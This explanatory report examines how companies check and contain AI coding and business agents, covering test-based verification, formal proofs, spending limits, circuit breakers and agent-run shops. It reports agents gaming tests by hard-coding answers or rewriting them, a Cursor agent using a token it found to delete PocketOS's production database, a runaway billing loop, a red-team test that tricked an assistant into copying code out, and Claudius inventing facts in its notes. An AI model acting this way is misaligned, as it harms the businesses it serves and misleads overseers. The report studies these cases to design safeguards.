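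Few companies have a reference as reliable as GCC to check their software against. The warehouse company has no second pricing tool that it knows to be correct. Its best substitute is probably a set of old quotes that employees worked out by hand, which cover only the kinds of customers it has already had. Carlini considers a nearly perfect test essential because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem.

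### What still broke

The finished compiler had faults that the 99% pass rate did not reveal. To start on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers, Linux needs a small piece of older, 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands this part to GCC. The programs that assemble its output into a finished file were also still buggy. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with none.

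Towards the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up automatic tests to block such changes, which helped, but new features and fixes still frequently broke working code. Attempts to remove several of the remaining limitations did not fully succeed. Opus 4.6 is several versions old, so newer agents would probably get further.

Chris Lattner, known for the compiler project LLVM, did review the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner thinks design and stewardship become more important once agents do the programming. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, worries that programmers might deploy software they have never verified themselves. The compiler was a test of what the model could do, but other teams have used the same approach for products.

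### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), a co-founder of the company, calls the result a software factory in the post *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Because the post comes from a co-founder and gives no error rates, it is better evidence of the factory's methods than of its reliability.

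The team began with ordinary tests, and the agents soon took shortcuts. If a test only requires a function to return "true", an agent can write a function that does nothing else. The warehouse company could have the same problem. Suppose one of its tests requires a quote of $2,000 for 100 pallets. The coding agent can pass it by calculating the price correctly or by writing a rule that returns $2,000 whenever someone enters 100. If the test is stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite the test.

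StrongDM therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code. A scenario for the pricing tool might describe a fish importer who needs space for 140 pallets for six weeks and then extends the contract. An agent that has never seen the scenario can't write a special rule for it. A language model judges the outcome, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

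A high average can hide a serious fault. If 980 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, satisfaction is 98%. The 20 failures may be scattered, or they may be all the runs for customers with frozen goods, in which case the tool is useless for those customers. The company would have to look at the results by type of customer to find out.

Hidden scenarios also become less informative with use. In McCarthy's description, the scenarios drive the agents' work until the code converges. If agents learn from each failed run what to change, they can gradually fit the code to the scenarios without reading them. A company could guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a final test and giving the agents no feedback from them.

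The factory's products depend on outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. StrongDM built simulated copies of six of these services so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without exceeding the real services' limits. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains that the copies also let the company test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in a live service. But a copy contains only the behaviour its builders knew about. If agents misunderstand how Okta reports an expired login and build the same mistake into both the product and the copy, the product will pass every scenario and then fail with a real customer.

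Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises StrongDM for treating human review as an obstacle when its product is security software. The criticism is fair, because customers buy such software to keep intruders out and can't easily judge whether it does. Outsiders also have little to examine. StrongDM released the coding agent at the centre of its factory, but Willison found that the release consisted of three text files and no code.

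On 15 January 2026, three weeks before McCarthy's post, Delinea announced that it would buy StrongDM to combine the two firms' access controls (Delinea, 2026). It completed the purchase on 5 March (Ordman, 2026). The sale is weak evidence of the quality of the factory's software, because Delinea wanted the existing products.

### Agent reviewers and clean-up agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published a more detailed account of a similar project, again by a member of the team. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself since August 2025. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, including documentation and internal tools, and hundreds of employees had used it. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, and they estimate that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as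 long.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes a proposed change and reviews it. Codex then asks other agents for reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this until every reviewing agent is satisfied. People may read the change but don't have to, and Codex often merges it into the product without them. The reviewing agents are less useful if they overlook the same errors as the agent that wrote the change.

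Codex can also try out its work by starting a separate copy of the application for each change, operating it through a browser and reading its logs. When it repairs a reported bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. An engineer can watch both videos in much less time than it takes to read the code, but they show only the situation Codex chose to record.

Other checks are fixed rules that programs enforce automatically, such as limits on file size and on which parts of the code may depend on which. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message explains how to repair the code. The rules turn some silent faults into explicit errors, which agents noticed much more often in Kraishan's experiment with planted faults.

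Codex also spread bad patterns by copying them from existing code. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and had agents regularly search for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo says most of these repairs take less than a minute to review. The team stops few changes before they are merged, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true of an internal product, but a warehouse company that has signed contracts at the wrong price can't correct them by changing the code.

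Lopopolo doesn't know how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software author Martin Fowler's website, recommends directing human input to where it matters most rather than eliminating it.

### Why reading does not keep up

The main argument for these methods is that tests can check more code than people have time to read. Suppose an engineer can read 500 lines an hour. Reading OpenAI's million lines once would take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. Three engineers have about 66 working weeks between them in five months, so a single reading would have taken about three-quarters of their time. Agents also change the same lines repeatedly, and each change would need another reading. A test takes time to write, but it can then run on every change with almost no further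 effort.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reading time grew in proportion, an engineer who used to spend an hour reviewing a colleague's code for the day would now need more than 45 hours.

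Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of the same company because they measure different things. If an engineer describes a change and Claude writes all of it, the change counts towards Anthropic's 90% and would also count towards Google DeepMind's 88%. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too. Neither figure shows how much of the code a person read before it went live, because an engineer can steer a change without reading it.

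### What maintainers would reject

The argument depends on the quality of the tests, and a test covers only what someone thought to specify. METR (2026) measured how often code passes its tests but isn't good enough to use. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems in the software they maintain, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs that Kim and colleagues also used. Five models wrote the solutions, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

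Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR therefore divided all acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The share of problems solved was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also checked solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work.

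The maintainers rejected solutions mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were badly written, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more solutions that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would previously have failed the tests passed them but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the code quality.

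This shift matters for companies that have stopped reading code. Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't match human taste as long as it is correct and future agents can work with it. Some of the rejected solutions would have met that standard, but others passed the tests even though they failed to fix the problem or broke something else. SWE-bench hides its grading tests from agents, but that was not enough to stop these faulty solutions from passing.

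The one-half figure does not apply directly to current fleets. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. All five models are more than a year old. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual.

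OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. A model that has memorized the accepted human solution should be more likely to produce code the maintainers would accept, so the gap could be wider on new problems. In a separate article on coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests written to confirm one particular change can also reject other correct solutions.

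In METR's study, the maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human-written solutions, although their projects had already accepted them. Many of these disagreements were about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written solutions as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Still, if a company has one person read every change, a second person might not reach the same verdict.

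### Security flaws and ageing code

Tests are especially weak evidence of security. They usually check that a program does what it should, but a security flaw lets someone do something the program shouldn't allow. Suppose customers of the warehouse company can see one another's quotes by changing a number in the web address. Every test of the prices would still pass, because the quotes are correct. METR's maintainers had no separate category for such flaws, and neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports how many their teams have found.

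Carlini and Lopopolo both saw agents damage code as they extended it, but neither counted how often this happened. Faults that tests miss can build up unless clean-up agents look for them. OpenAI's team merged about 70 changes a week. If one change in 100 introduced a fault that no test caught, the code would gain 0.7 faults a week. If clean-up agents found and fixed a tenth of the remaining faults each week, the number would level off at seven, because they would then remove 0.7 a week as well.

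Now suppose half of the new faults are of a kind the clean-up rules don't describe. The number of faults the rules do describe levels off at 3.5, but the number of others grows by 0.35 a week, or about 18 a year, for as long as the team keeps adding features. Cleaning more often would not remove them. Someone has to notice the new kind of fault, perhaps because a customer complains, and add a rule for it.

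### Proofs instead of reading

Formal verification is the strongest alternative to reading code. A person or a machine states precisely what a program must do and proves mathematically that it does this for every input. Until recently, this took too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

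The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 18 billion billion inputs of just eight bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 500,000 years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs of these statements establish that the tested programs end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes.

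The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Nobody has to read them to trust them, because the core of a program called Rocq checks every step and rejects a proof if Claude has made a mistake in it. By contrast, a bad argument can persuade an agent that reviews another agent's code.

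Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to write past the end of the memory reserved for them, which attackers can often exploit. People had written and tested these libraries over many years, so human-written code can contain undetected flaws too. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version and does not cover a company that still uses the old one.

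Agents can also write a program and its proof together. The blog kirancodes describes ten agents that built a data compression library and proved it correct without human help. In principle, a fleet could routinely deliver its code this way.

### What a proof leaves out

The 239 proofs apply to a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory. They assume that the program does one thing at a time and loads no other code while it runs. They don't cover faulty hardware, larger inputs or functions that the original fuzz tests never called. Most business software runs on x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

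Both projects proved properties of the machine code rather than the source code, so the proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs. A company could use a compiler that no person has read, such as the one Carlini's agents wrote, and then verify the program it produced.

A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with these logic bugs, in which software violates an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, a pricing tool might charge less for 200 pallets than for 100. Automated tools rarely notice logic bugs because nothing crashes. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

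A proof can rule out logic bugs only if someone first writes down the rule the code must follow. This is easiest where a precise standard already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published specification. Claude also produced a program that runs part of the Python language, with a proof that it behaves like the standard version. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both versions, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so turned out to be known special cases. This test was useful despite the proof, because the proof relies on a written description of how Python behaves, and only a test against the real Python can show whether that description is accurate.

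Specialists in verification think the main difficulty is describing the software accurately. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of Anthropic's own software packages into mathematical form, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not a way to show that the code is correct, because a proof about a description doesn't cover the parts of the software that the description gets wrong or leaves out. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this point, but it follows from what a proof is.

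Even software written by specialists can contain bugs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries by Cryspen, a firm known for formally verified encryption software. The two firms are in a bitter dispute about how Cryspen handled the report, so the paper is one side's account.

Formal verification therefore still requires people to read, but it changes what they read. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which people checked every definition and statement to be proved against the mathematics it was supposed to express. This took more human effort than any other part of the project, mainly because Claude's definitions were hard to read and needed repeated revision.

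For the pricing tool, one such statement might be that no quote is below the cost of storing the goods, calculated using the electricity price in the forecast. A manager could read and approve that sentence in a minute, and a proof could guarantee that the code obeys it for every customer. If the forecast still contained last year's electricity price, the proof would be valid but the quotes would be too low.

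## A deleted database and a runaway accounting agent

Tests and proofs apply to a program, but they don't limit what an agent can do to a company's live systems while it works, or how much it can spend. In two incidents that became public in 2026, an agent met a small obstacle during routine work and kept trying to get past it. One deleted a company's main database, and the other ran up a bill of about $50,000. Alexis observes in *Why AI agents go rogue* (2026) that the risk grows when an agent has no safe way to stop at an obstacle.

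### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, told the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His account and later reports give this sequence:

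1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a login credential didn't match.
2. It searched files that had nothing to do with the task and found an API token for Railway, the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's data. Such a token works like a password for programs.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted a storage volume.
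4. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, and its recent backups. Both were gone about nine seconds later.

Railway's software ran the command without requiring confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later wrote a confession listing the ones it had broken. But as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent never exceeded its access. Its token allowed the command, and the safety rules were only text in its instructions.

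The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises some caution about the details, because part of the story comes from the chatbot itself. A language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour. Railway has confirmed the token, the command and the deletion, so the main doubt is why the agent did it.

### How the data came back

At first, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup and, according to Botcrawl, began rebuilding newer records from calendars, emails and the payment service Stripe. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Some summaries omit the recovery, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, which lists a 30-hour outage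 and significant data loss.

Other customers could not count on the same outcome. Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee answered that deletions through the API, the interface for programs, were immediate and permanent. Customers could undo a deletion within 48 hours only if they had made it in the dashboard, the web page for managing their systems.

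Crane criticised Cursor and Railway, and accused the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had already built many safeguards, but the agent had bypassed them by using an old part of the API. Tom's Hardware reads this as admitting some blame. That seems fair, because the safeguards for people who clicked the wrong button didn't protect customers whose scripts or agents sent the wrong command.

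In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

### Credentials that allow less

PocketOS also had a separate test environment, but the token made the separation ineffective. According to Railway (2026), the token was long-lived and valid for the whole account, and the agent found it on a developer's machine. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such deletions.

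The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The warehouse company's coding agent could have a credential that works only on a test copy of the website. A separate release program would hold the credential for the live site and publish only versions that had passed the tests. If the agent tried to delete the live database, the cloud provider would reject the request and return an error message.

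This works only if the agent can't find a more powerful credential elsewhere. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, recommends isolating the credentials on developers' machines so that extensions can't read API keys or long-lived tokens. The report gives this advice after describing an attack by criminals, but isolation would have helped PocketOS too. Expiring tokens would also have helped, because a token that lasts an hour is probably useless by the time an agent finds it in an old file. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and consent for specific kinds of access, according to daily.dev.

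Permissions can also be too broad. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes a test in which Mandiant's staff deceived a company's internal AI assistant, which managed the company's code and had permission to connect to GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for their own GitHub account. It then copied sensitive internal code there. Because every connection went to an approved website, a rule about websites could not stop the copying, but a rule that allowed only the company's own GitHub account would have stopped it.

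Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act alone and can't audit everything they do. These organisations might not know which credentials their agents have used, which would make it hard to decide which ones to revoke.

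### Deletion that can be undone

By 1 May, Railway had changed its API so that customers can undo any volume deletion within 48 hours. The delete command now starts a timer, and Railway emails the customer a link to restore the volume. If the customer doesn't use the link before the timer runs out, the software removes the volume. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the timer runs in Temporal, a program that keeps track of long-running processes. Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

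The protection depends on someone noticing within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could not work. But 24 April was a Friday, and if the agent had deleted a volume that employees used only on weekdays, the 48 hours would have passed before anyone returned to work.

A company can also keep its backups with a different provider, or at least under a credential that no agent holds, so that an agent that deletes the database by mistake can't delete the backups too. The backups have to be recent. With a three-month-old copy, the warehouse company would lose its records of every contract it had signed since.

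Delayed deletion can confuse the person or agent who requested it. A Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deleted volumes were still on the volume list. The customer concluded that the commands had failed and kept repeating them. An agent that checks its work against the list could make the same mistake, and might then look for another way to delete the volume. The list would be clearer if it marked such volumes as awaiting deletion.

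Some actions, such as sending a quote, cannot be undone. The warehouse company could hold each quote for ten minutes before sending it, so that automatic checks have time to run. It could require a person's approval for actions with larger consequences.

### One corrupted value and 15,000 calls

The second incident took place at a financial services company that Mandiant did not name, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from Mandiant's report. The company used an agent to find and resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases.

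One record contained a corrupted null, a marker that normally means a field has no value. The agent called a tool to format the record, and the tool failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the problem by itself, making paid API calls each time. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

The tool returned an explicit error, which the agent evidently noticed, but the agent's response to it caused the damage. Churchill, whose firm runs its own fleet of agents, argues that an agent should stop and call a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. Every job in that fleet has to end as shipped, blocked or killed, and "blocked" gives an agent an acceptable way to finish without having solved the problem.

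### What a spending limit would have done

At an even rate, the agent made about four calls a second, and each call cost about $3.33.

| Limit | Calls before the agent stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 | 7 seconds |
| $500 | 150 | 36 seconds |
| $5,000 | 1,500 | 6 minutes |
| None | 15,000 | 1 hour |

The harness has to enforce a limit of this kind before each call. It adds the highest possible cost of the next call to the amount already spent. If the total would exceed the limit, it refuses the call, stops the agent and alerts a person. When several agents share a budget, the harness also has to reserve the money for each call before making it. Otherwise ten agents could each spend the same remaining $3.33.

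A fleet also needs a limit on its total spending. If each new agent gets its own $500 budget, an orchestrator stuck in a loop can keep starting agents and spend any amount without any agent exceeding its budget.

Billing alerts are much slower than alerts based on activity logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs an action within minutes, but the action's cost appears in the billing data a day later. If a log-based alert had stopped the accounting agent after five minutes, the company would have lost about $4,200. A billing alert would have come long after the agent had spent the full $50,000.

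A budget or spending cap may not be a hard limit either. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant who had set a budget of about $7 before an attacker found a forgotten API key and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill came to about $18,400, exceeding both the budget and a spending cap of $1,400. A runaway agent could get past the same settings, though no agent caused this bill. A company can check its limit by setting it to one dollar in a test account and trying to spend two dollars.

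Even a working $500 limit would have prevented only part of the damage, because the agent could still have made 150 calls, some of which might have altered live records. Churchill suggests that the agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. With that restriction, it could still have wasted money but could not have disrupted transactions.

### Circuit breakers

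A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a process when errors, spending or repetition pass a limit. Software engineers used them long before agents existed, mainly to prevent one broken service from causing everything that depends on it to fail. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, tested one that trips after five failures in 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, the other parts of the system receive a standard fallback response instead of waiting for the broken part.

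If every call by the accounting agent had counted as a failure, this breaker would have tripped after little more than a second. But it would have reset itself 30 seconds later, and the agent could have made another five calls. Over an hour, that comes to about 580 calls and $1,900. An automatic reset suits a service that is briefly overloaded, but for an agent stuck on a bad record, it would be better if the breaker stayed open until a person had looked at the record.

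The breaker might not have tripped. The formatting tool failed, but the agent may have spent most of its money on calls that worked, such as asking a model for another idea. A breaker that counts only error messages would have missed those calls, but a spending limit or a breaker that counts attempts on the same record would have caught them.

Another common safeguard is exponential backoff, in which the software waits twice as long after each failure. If the first wait is 1 second, a program makes only 12 attempts in the first hour. In one of the incidents Paul and Nandy collected, a system without backoff kept retrying after a tool returned a malformed response, and spent $2,400 over a weekend. Backoff is less reliable with agents, because an agent can rephrase its request each time, and the software may then treat every attempt as a new task.

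### What 150 incidents had in common

The deletion and the loop were both easy to notice, and incidents like these are probably over-represented in the news. Paul and Nandy's broader collection contains 150 failures in systems where several AI components work together. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies.

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If the warehouse company's website issues 50 quotes a day, a silent failure lasting 4.2 days would affect about 210 quotes, while a 12-minute crash would affect perhaps one. By the time someone discovered the silent failure, Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion would also have closed.

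The true figures are probably worse than 51% and 4.2 days, because both leave out silent failures that nobody discovered. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had affected users or set off an alarm, and if someone had established its cause.

One company's system answered questions from a collection of documents. It used a model to convert each document and question into a list of numbers, then picked the documents whose numbers were most similar to the question's. A scheduled job switched to a new model for the documents but not for the questions, so the two sets of numbers could no longer be meaningfully compared. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still retrieved the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant. It wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days, until a user complained.

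Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components, planted 23 kinds of fault in it and ran each one 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a failing component | Faults reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 (−89%) |
| Quality gate | Scores the output of one component before the next uses it | Caught 73% of silent degradation |
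| Isolation | Gives each component its own share of memory and requests | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether the output makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks |
| Typed interface | Rejects data in the wrong format | Prevented 92% of failures in passing data between components |

A quality gate would have helped the company with the mismatched numbers. The gate in the experiment required an average similarity of at least 0.62, so it would have passed the old results, which scored 0.78, and blocked the new ones, which scored 0.41.

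The percentages are likely to be lower in practice. Paul and Nandy planted one fault for each type in their own classification and tested safeguards they had chosen with those types in mind. A company will also meet faults that nobody has classified. The test system had far fewer parts than many business systems and ran on two small, old models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

Paul and Nandy also found that systems with at least three of the safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. They concede that basic monitoring is a weak baseline, since many companies already use retries with backoff. The comparison also has little bearing on silent failures in real companies, which took days just to discover.

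### Checking the meaning as well as the format

Most of the AI failures in the study produced no error code. A circuit breaker that trips only on error codes would miss them, so Paul and Nandy recommend that it also monitor the quality of the output, which requires checking what the output means.

The table shows how three checks would treat the electricity price in the research agent's report if the correct price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

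| Reported price | Is it a number with a unit? | Is it between 5 and 40 cents? | Is the source less than a month old? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not available" | Fails | – | – |
| 140 cents | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 12 cents, from last year's page | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 12 cents, from a current page about another region | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The format check is the easiest to write and the least likely to raise false alarms. The range check needs someone who knows what electricity normally costs, and it would reject a genuine price of 45 cents in an energy crisis. The date check works only if the research agent passes on the date of its source. None of the three catches a price for the wrong region. Someone would have to anticipate that error and write a check that compares the page with the warehouse's location.

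Checks on meaning also take time. In the experiment, quality gates added 120 milliseconds to a typical request and semantic validators added 80 to 150, whereas a circuit breaker added less than two. For systems that must respond very quickly, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background and holding back only high-stakes output. However, a background check can catch a wrong quote only after the customer has received it. A warehouse's customers will hardly notice a quarter of a second, so the company could finish its checks before showing them a price.

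## Shops, a café and online businesses run by agents

Since 2025, a few AI companies have let agents run whole businesses. The agents set prices, order stock, deal with customers and sometimes hire staff. These businesses are small, and most have lost money. They run for weeks or months, long enough for an agent to forget what it did earlier.

### An office shop that sold below cost

One of the first of these shops was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payments, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models, put a single agent in charge of it, named Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take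 into account at once, so the agent kept notes.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from selling a large batch of metal cubes below cost.

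Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.40. The discount lowers the price to $1.80, so the shop loses 20 cents on almost every sale. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

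On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. It shows a weakness of using notes as memory, since an agent can write something false in them and later rely on it.

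Many customers deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave, so its losses were probably larger than an ordinary shop's would be. But the agent turned down $100 for a $15 product without anyone tricking it.

### Better tools and a procedure

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. The agent got software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Its inventory list now always showed what each item had cost. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

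The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept changing the model, the tools and the instructions, and employees gradually lost interest in haggling. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. This probably worked because the research brought in information from outside the conversation. A persuasive customer can make a discount seem reasonable but can't change what the supplier charges. The requirement also applies to every such request, so the agent doesn't have to remember what it learned from its last mistake.

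The warehouse company could make a similar rule that its research agent must open the supplier's current tariff before reporting an electricity price, though someone still has to know which step to require.

Anthropic also added an agent that designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of these products made a profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that teams do well when the work divides easily, although Anthropic did not test the same two agents with overlapping roles.

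### A manager that approved most requests

The least successful addition was Seymour Cash, a managing agent that Anthropic hoped would stop Claudius from giving away money. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval.

| Concession to customers | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
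| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The fall in discounts looks like a success, but a discount costs the shop part of the price and a refund costs all of it. Let D, G, R and C be the amounts the shop used to lose each month through discounts, gifts, refunds and credits. If the average size of each concession stays the same, the manager saves

0.8D + 0.5G − 2R − C

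Suppose D is $200, G is $100 and C is $50. If the shop used to refund $60 a month, the manager saves the shop $40. If it used to refund $100, the manager costs it $40. Anthropic did not publish these amounts, but it suspects that the business may have become profitable despite the manager.

The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Some leniency is justified, such as a refund for an order that never arrives, but this rate seems high for a manager that was supposed to correct an overly generous shopkeeper and whose own rules required a profit margin of at least 50%. The manager may not have caused the fall in discounts either, because Anthropic had also improved the instructions and customers had stopped pressing for deals.

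Its paperwork was unreliable too. One progress report gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

Anthropic's explanation is that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

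### The onion contract

An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The managing agent was enthusiastic and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop would owe the customer $100 if the market price were $0.90, and the customer would owe the shop $100 if it were $0.40.

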